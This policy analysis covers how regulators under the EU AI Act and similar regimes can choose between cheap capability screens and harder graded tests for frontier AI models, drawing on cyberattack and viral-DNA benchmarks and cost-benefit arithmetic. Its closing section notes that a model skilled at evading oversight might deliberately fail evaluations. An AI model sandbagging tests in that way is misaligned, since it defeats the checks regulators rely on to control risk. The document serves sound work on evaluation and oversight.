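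Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on flaw 14 because its web address was too short. Doubling the length four times would have been enough, and even an unskilled attacker could have done that with a fuzzer, a program that automatically tries many variations of an input. Regulators should treat a near miss like this almost as a pass, because an attacker can fix it without expertise or a better model.

Better tools made a large difference in BountyBench, as they had in the Naptime project. The model o3 repaired 90% of the flaws with Codex but only 35% with the simple scaffolding. Codex has a dedicated tool for editing files, while agents with the simple scaffolding had to edit them through general commands and had tighter limits on their work. On one task, GPT-4.1 with the simple scaffolding spent many steps trying to insert its repair into the code. Better software could fix this problem without any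 change to the model.

### Step scores in biology

The same approach works outside cybersecurity. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests agents separately on some of the practical tasks involved in assembling a virus's DNA. It compares them with PhD biologists who also had at least two years of coding experience. The best models matched or beat the experts on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity.

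A model's weakness in creative work would hold back someone using it to design a new virus. It would matter less to someone copying a published method, since other scientists have already done the creative part. Before regulators can judge the danger from a model's weakest score, they have to ask whether the attack they are worried about includes the step that score measures.

The Active Site laboratory trial shows no single bottleneck in the plasmid task. Among the people with AI who requested materials for the task, 20% succeeded. A workable plan for everyone in this group might have raised that rate to about 41%, and perfect laboratory skills for those who already had a workable plan would have raised it to 48%. A regulator watching this route would therefore need to track both the quality of models' advice and the ease of the laboratory work.

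### Where the grades can mislead

Step scores depend on how the designers divide the task. McFadyen and colleagues describe The Last Ones as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and a model's percentage can change depending on which are counted. Suppose a model completes the first 16 of 32 steps, a score of 50%. If the designers had combined those 16 steps into four larger ones and left the rest alone, the same performance would score 4 out of 20, or 20%. Step counts are useful for comparing models on the same network, but the percentage of steps completed is not proportional to the danger a model poses.

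Partial credit can also reward work that causes no harm. A model that maps a network and then stops has stolen nothing, and its user could have made the map with ordinary software. Other partial results are dangerous by themselves, such as a stolen administrator password, which a criminal could use even if the model can't. Evaluators should therefore say what an attacker would gain at each milestone.

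Combining the grades into one number can also hide an important change in what a model can do. PACEbench gives a weight of 0.2 to single machines, 0.3 to groups of machines, 0.3 to chains of attacks and 0.2 to machines behind a firewall. Breaking into an undefended single machine therefore has the same weight as getting past a firewall, which Liu and colleagues say would mark a critical leap in capability. No model they tested got past one. A regulator should ask for the four scores separately, because a first success against a firewall might barely change the total.

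A fixed list of steps can miss other ways to reach the goal. In CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 found and repaired a flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its repair stopped the crash caused by the expected flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. In most of its successes, it apparently found a different flaw. Shi and colleagues counted these as successes, but an evaluator who accepted only the expected flaw would have reported a score about a third as high.

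Under the original CyberGym's stricter rule, an input fails if it still crashes the repaired program. While checking such inputs, Wang and colleagues discovered ten previously unknown flaws. The agents had failed the assigned task, but triggering unknown flaws is more worrying than passing it. BountyBench may also give no credit to an agent that finds a real flaw outside the benchmark's list. Someone has to read the failed runs to find these cases.

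Difficulty labels can be wrong too. The organisers of the competition behind HonestCyberEval rated nine of its 14 flaws as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o each triggered three of the four hard flaws but only one of the three easy ones. An evaluator who stopped testing after the models failed two easy tasks would have badly underestimated both.

Measured human performance is a better basis for difficulty labels than opinion. PACEbench uses the share of human practitioners who solved each of its 17 single-machine tasks, which ranges from 30% to 86%. Other benchmarks use the time the fastest human team needed, but Gekker and colleagues note that some cryptography puzzles take a long time only because a computer has to try many possible keys. The human team may have understood the solution within minutes. What people find hard may also differ from what models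 find hard, so evaluators should check that weaker models fail the tasks labelled hard more often than those labelled easy.

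## When to demand a harder test

A regulator learns more from graded tests than from a screen, but graded tests cost more and take longer. They may also require the developer to give outsiders access to an unreleased model. So a regulator needs a way to decide when a screen is enough.

### The EU's proportionality test

In the EU this is partly a legal question. The principle of proportionality requires public authorities to match their measures to their aims, so a demand for an evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation is suitable if it tells the regulator enough about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

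- **Realistic:** the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and messy inputs.
- **Sensitive:** the test can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither saturated nor impossibly hard.
- **Specific:** the test measures something that matters to the risk, such as a step in an attack.
- **Rigorous:** the evaluators follow the standards of measurement science, so that the results are valid and reliable.

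A test can meet these criteria for one model and not for another. HonestCyberEval distinguished between the models of 2024, but o1-preview already triggered 13 of its 14 flaws, so the test is probably not sensitive enough for a leading model of late 2026.

A demand for a harder test is necessary if no other evaluation would be at least as effective and less of a burden. The burden consists of the money, computing time and staff needed to develop and run the test, plus any intrusion into the developer's business. For example, evaluators may need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt a service.

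A demand is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. The regulator has to consider the latest estimate of the risk, how reliable that estimate is, and how large the developer is. It also matters whether the developer caused the difficulty, for instance by announcing a release date that leaves only a week for testing.

EU courts give regulators some discretion over complex technical judgements like these, because a court would be no better placed to make them afterwards.

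### Starting cheap

Mougan and colleagues picture the choice as a graph of burden against effectiveness, where each evaluation method is a curve and each point on it is one version of the method. The regulator first rules out every version below a minimum effectiveness. At each level above that, only the least burdensome version is necessary. These versions form the Pareto frontier, and balancing means choosing a point on it.

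Suppose a regulator would learn as much from a small part of BountyBench as from HonestCyberEval run with many more attempts. If the BountyBench run is less of a burden on the developer, the regulator can't demand the longer HonestCyberEval run. In the paper's example, HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym are each the least burdensome way to learn a certain amount, so a regulator could justify any of the three, depending on how much it needs to know.

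The paper recommends starting with a test that is easy to run and stopping if the model clearly fails. If the model passes, or if the result is unclear or the test is saturated, the evaluators move on to more realistic tasks, longer runs and better tools. They continue until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The precautionary principle in EU law also gives the regulator a reason to continue while doubts remain.

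The paper gives no figure for "confident enough". A regulator can get one by asking whether another test could change its decision.

### What another test is worth

In the worked example, 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones pass the easy screen. Suppose the screen is used on a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost society 1,000 (in millions of euros, say). Safeguards cost 50 and prevent the whole loss, so they are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 50/1,000, or 5%.

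Without a test, releasing the model unprotected has an expected cost of 10% × 1,000 = 100. The safeguards cost 50, so the regulator should require them.

With the screen, the regulator can drop the safeguards for models that fail. It keeps them for the 63.8% that pass, and misses the 0.2% of models that are dangerous but fail:

63.8% × 50 + 0.2% × 1,000 = 31.9 + 2 = 33.9

The screen therefore saves about 16, and is worth requiring if it costs less than that.

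After a pass, the probability of danger is 15.4%, so without further testing the safeguards stay. Suppose a graded test gives the right answer 90% of the time, for dangerous and harmless models alike. It flags 22.3% of the models that passed the screen, and the regulator keeps the safeguards for those. It wrongly clears 1.54%:

22.3% × 50 + 1.54% × 1,000 = 11.1 + 15.4 = 26.5

This is 23.5 less than the cost of keeping the safeguards for every model that passed the screen, so the graded test is worth requiring if it costs less than 23.5.

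The hard test in the worked example, which half of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones pass, saves nothing here:

| Second test, after a pass on the screen | Probability of danger if the result is worrying | Probability of danger if the result is reassuring | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded test, right 90% of the time | 62% | 2.0% | 23.5 |
| Hard test that misses half of dangerous models | 82% | 8.5% | 0 |

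Even after a fail on the hard test, the probability of danger is above 5%, so the regulator keeps the safeguards whatever the result.

The hard test becomes useful if the regulator has a more drastic option, such as keeping the model off the market. Suppose that option costs 300 and prevents all of the loss, while the safeguards prevent only 60% of it. A pass on the hard test would then justify keeping the model off the market, because releasing it with safeguards would have an expected cost of 378. About 9% of the models that reach this stage would pass, so the test would be worth about 7.

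The regulator could also skip the screen and give every model the graded test. Before counting the price of the tests, the expected cost would be 19.0, compared with 18.9 for using both tests in order. The screen is therefore useful mainly because 36% of models never need the graded test. If the graded test costs 10, the screen is worth running first only if it costs less than about 3.7.

### How far to trust the calculation

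These figures assume that the errors of the two tests are independent, so that the graded test is as accurate for models that passed the screen as for models in general. That may be too optimistic, because harmless models that pass the screen are probably more capable than those that fail, and the graded test may wrongly flag more of them. If the graded test were right about only 60% of the harmless models that pass the screen, the saving would fall from 23.5 to 10.8.

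Missing dangerous models is a bigger problem. If the graded test missed more than about 26% of the dangerous models that reached it, a reassuring result would leave the probability of danger above 5%, and the test would save nothing. Poor elicitation could easily cause a miss rate that high. A regulator should therefore check how well the developer will run a harder test before demanding it.

The screen can change the decision only if the starting estimate is between about 3% and 51%. Below 3%, the regulator would leave the safeguards off even after a pass, and above 51% it would keep them even after a fail.

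A developer making the same calculation for itself might reach a different answer. If it would bear only a tenth of the harm, safeguards would be worthwhile to it only if the probability of danger were above 50%. It would therefore release the model without safeguards whether the model passed or failed the screen, and would have no reason to pay for the screen. This is a good argument for requiring tests by law.

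Mougan and colleagues might object to rating a test with a single number. They argue that one test can be more informative about some aspects of a risk and less informative about others, so comparing tests takes several measures and some judgement. The calculation above covers only one risk and one decision, and its inputs are guesses. It is still useful because it requires the regulator to state what it would do after each result. If the regulator would do the same thing after every result, its demand for a test is hard to defend as proportionate.

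### What EU law requires

The AI Act applies a simple filter before anyone tests a model's abilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends this kind of filter because developers can estimate the number of operations before training and outsiders can check it. The paper also calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommends using it to decide which models need closer testing and then using the test results to help choose safeguards.

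Article 55 of the Act requires developers of such models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta, which must still obey Article 55, has not.

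Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a stage of training or a change in who can use the model. If the results are worrying, developers must test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

Developers must carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market, whatever the lighter tests found. A clear fail on a lighter test can save work during development, but a new leading model still needs the full assessment.

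In the full assessment, Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations suited to the model and the risk, including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. Appendix 3 of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets their standard. Developers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. They must also give evaluators enough computing time for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores.

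The developer then reports the results to the AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for more. Five samples may expose a common fault, such as a formatting error in every answer, but they will often miss a rarer one. If a fault spoils 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five samples contains it.

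The Code comes closest to accepting a lightweight test as sufficient in its rule for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can compare a new model with an older "safe reference model" on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. If the new model scores no higher, and the developer knows of no other reason to think it riskier, the developer does not have to bring in outside evaluators.

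The argument that a new model lacks a dangerous capability because it scores no higher than an older model is only as good as the evidence about the older model. A model can qualify as a reference simply because it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If nobody tested the older model well, a new model's matching scores offer little reassurance.

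### How the AI Office can ask for more

The AI Office can also act in stages, starting with informal talks or a request for information. Under *Article 92* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, it may evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the board of member states, and it must give the developer its reasons for requesting access.

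Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. It can request everything the developer's own employees can use, and more. It can also require the developer to switch off records of what the evaluators do. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a request for the weights is easier to justify if the evaluators plan to fine-tune the model than if they only want to ask it questions.

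A developer that refuses a harder test risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, but only if it finds preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Releasing a model without the required assessment could be a breach, even though the model passing a capability test is not one in itself.

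The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and independent outside evaluations. If their answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct its own evaluation.

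The Office will have to choose those cases carefully. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, but someone still has to design the tests and judge the results.

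### The United States and Britain

The US executive order of June 2026 also has two stages: a classified benchmark, then up to 30 days of early government access to the models the benchmark picks out.

Under the order, the benchmark works as a screen, but the second stage is voluntary, so the government can't use the order to insist on a harder test even if the benchmark result is alarming. The order also leaves little time for a series of tests. Its 30 days contain about 21 working days, and under the EU's Code at least 20 are appropriate for most single evaluations.

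California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they will handle severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer whose framework doesn't promise a second test probably wouldn't break the law by omitting one.

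In Britain, AISI has the skills to run hard tests but no regulation to enforce. How far it can go through its three tiers of testing depends on the developer's cooperation. It can test a model without permission once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

### Developers' own two-stage procedures

Developers can also commit in advance to a harder test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. Such a company can rely on inexpensive benchmarks as long as its models stay below preset scores for both general ability and dangerous skills, and have not been specially trained on chemical or biological data. As soon as one of these conditions fails, the company must start more intensive testing.

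The template leaves the scores blank but suggests benchmarks and gives reference results. On one biology test, for example, experts averaged 38.4%, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. METR advises setting the limit well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, so that a company begins serious testing before its model is as capable as they are.

In the second stage, the company looks for tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do and tries to show that its own model can't do them, even with further training and better tools. It repeats this when the effective computing power used for training has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. If it can't rule out a dangerous ability, it must add protections or stop development and deployment until it has them. An unclear result therefore has the same consequence as a pass. The regulator in the worked example likewise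 kept the safeguards when it had no test result.

METR warns that the second stage may be inadequate for companies at the frontier. Those companies' frameworks are often vaguer than the template. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

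Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. A regulator can't predict from such wording what a developer will do after a worrying result. But the scores measure only what the companies wrote, and the companies' behaviour may be better or worse. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 before it had proof that the model was dangerous.

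### When every leading model passes the screen

The cheap first screen is now of little use for the most capable models. In the earlier example of saturation, 99.9% of dangerous models and 98% of harmless ones passed it. With the same costs as above, the screen's value would fall from about 16 to 0.8, because the regulator could drop the safeguards only for the models that failed, which are fewer than 2% of the total.

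Under the tiered procedure, saturation is one reason to move to a harder test. A regulator can therefore usually skip the screen for a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic and start with a graded test, since running the screen first would only add work.

The screen still helps sort weaker models, and there may soon be many of those. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's limit of 10^25 operations within a few years. The AI Office could not examine them all in depth, so a quick test that most of them fail would save it a lot of work.

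### Whether there is time

A practical objection is that harder tests take longer than release schedules allow. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A 20-business-day evaluation takes four weeks, about half that interval, and two in a row would take nearly all of it.

Losses from delay can also exceed the benefit of a test. The graded test in the example saved 23.5. If a developer had to wait 20 working days for the result, and it and its customers together lost more than about 1.2 per day, the delay would cancel out the saving even if the test were free.

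One solution is to release the model with its safeguards on and run the graded test afterwards, so the developer can remove them if the result is reassuring. If the safeguards cost 50 over a year, keeping them on for four weeks costs about 4. Heim and Koessler similarly accept precautionary measures based on training compute, as long as developers can drop those that turn out to be unnecessary.

This doesn't work if the developer publishes the weights, so the harder test has to come first. It also works poorly if the worry is that the model will cause harm inside the company before release.

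Developers can save time by screening an unfinished model at the Code's trigger points during training and preparing a graded test if it passes. A fail at this stage is less reassuring, because the model may gain the ability in later training. The Code therefore requires a safety margin in case the model improves after an assessment or the evaluators underestimated it.

### Dangerous abilities without a cheap test

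Regulators can start with an easy-to-run test only if one exists. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) searched six well-known benchmarks, on subjects ranging from general knowledge to social bias, for questions relevant to 13 of the 14 capabilities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. They classified all 194,955 questions using an AI model that they had checked against human experts on 597 questions.

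| Capability | Relevant questions |
|---|---|
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Even failing every one of so few questions would establish little. If a model got all five autonomy questions wrong, the 95% upper bound on its success rate on similar questions would be 45%. If it got all 17 weapons questions wrong, the bound would be 16%.

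The study shows that a developer can't use low scores on the six benchmarks as direct evidence that its model lacks the dangerous abilities in the Code. At most, the developer could argue that a model so weak in general is unlikely to be good at anything dangerous, but developers of leading models can't make that argument. The study left out benchmarks designed specifically to measure these abilities, so it doesn't show that evaluators lack such tests. HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym test cyberattacks, RE-Bench tests AI research, and SecureBio has tests for biology.

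Evading oversight is particularly hard to screen for, because a model that is good at it might deliberately fail the test. A regulator therefore has to ask for more demanding evidence from the start, rather than begin with a simple test and stop at the first fail. This evidence could include tests in which evaluators can examine the model's chain of thought and internal workings. Until the regulator has it, it should base its decision about safeguards on the estimate it had before any testing.
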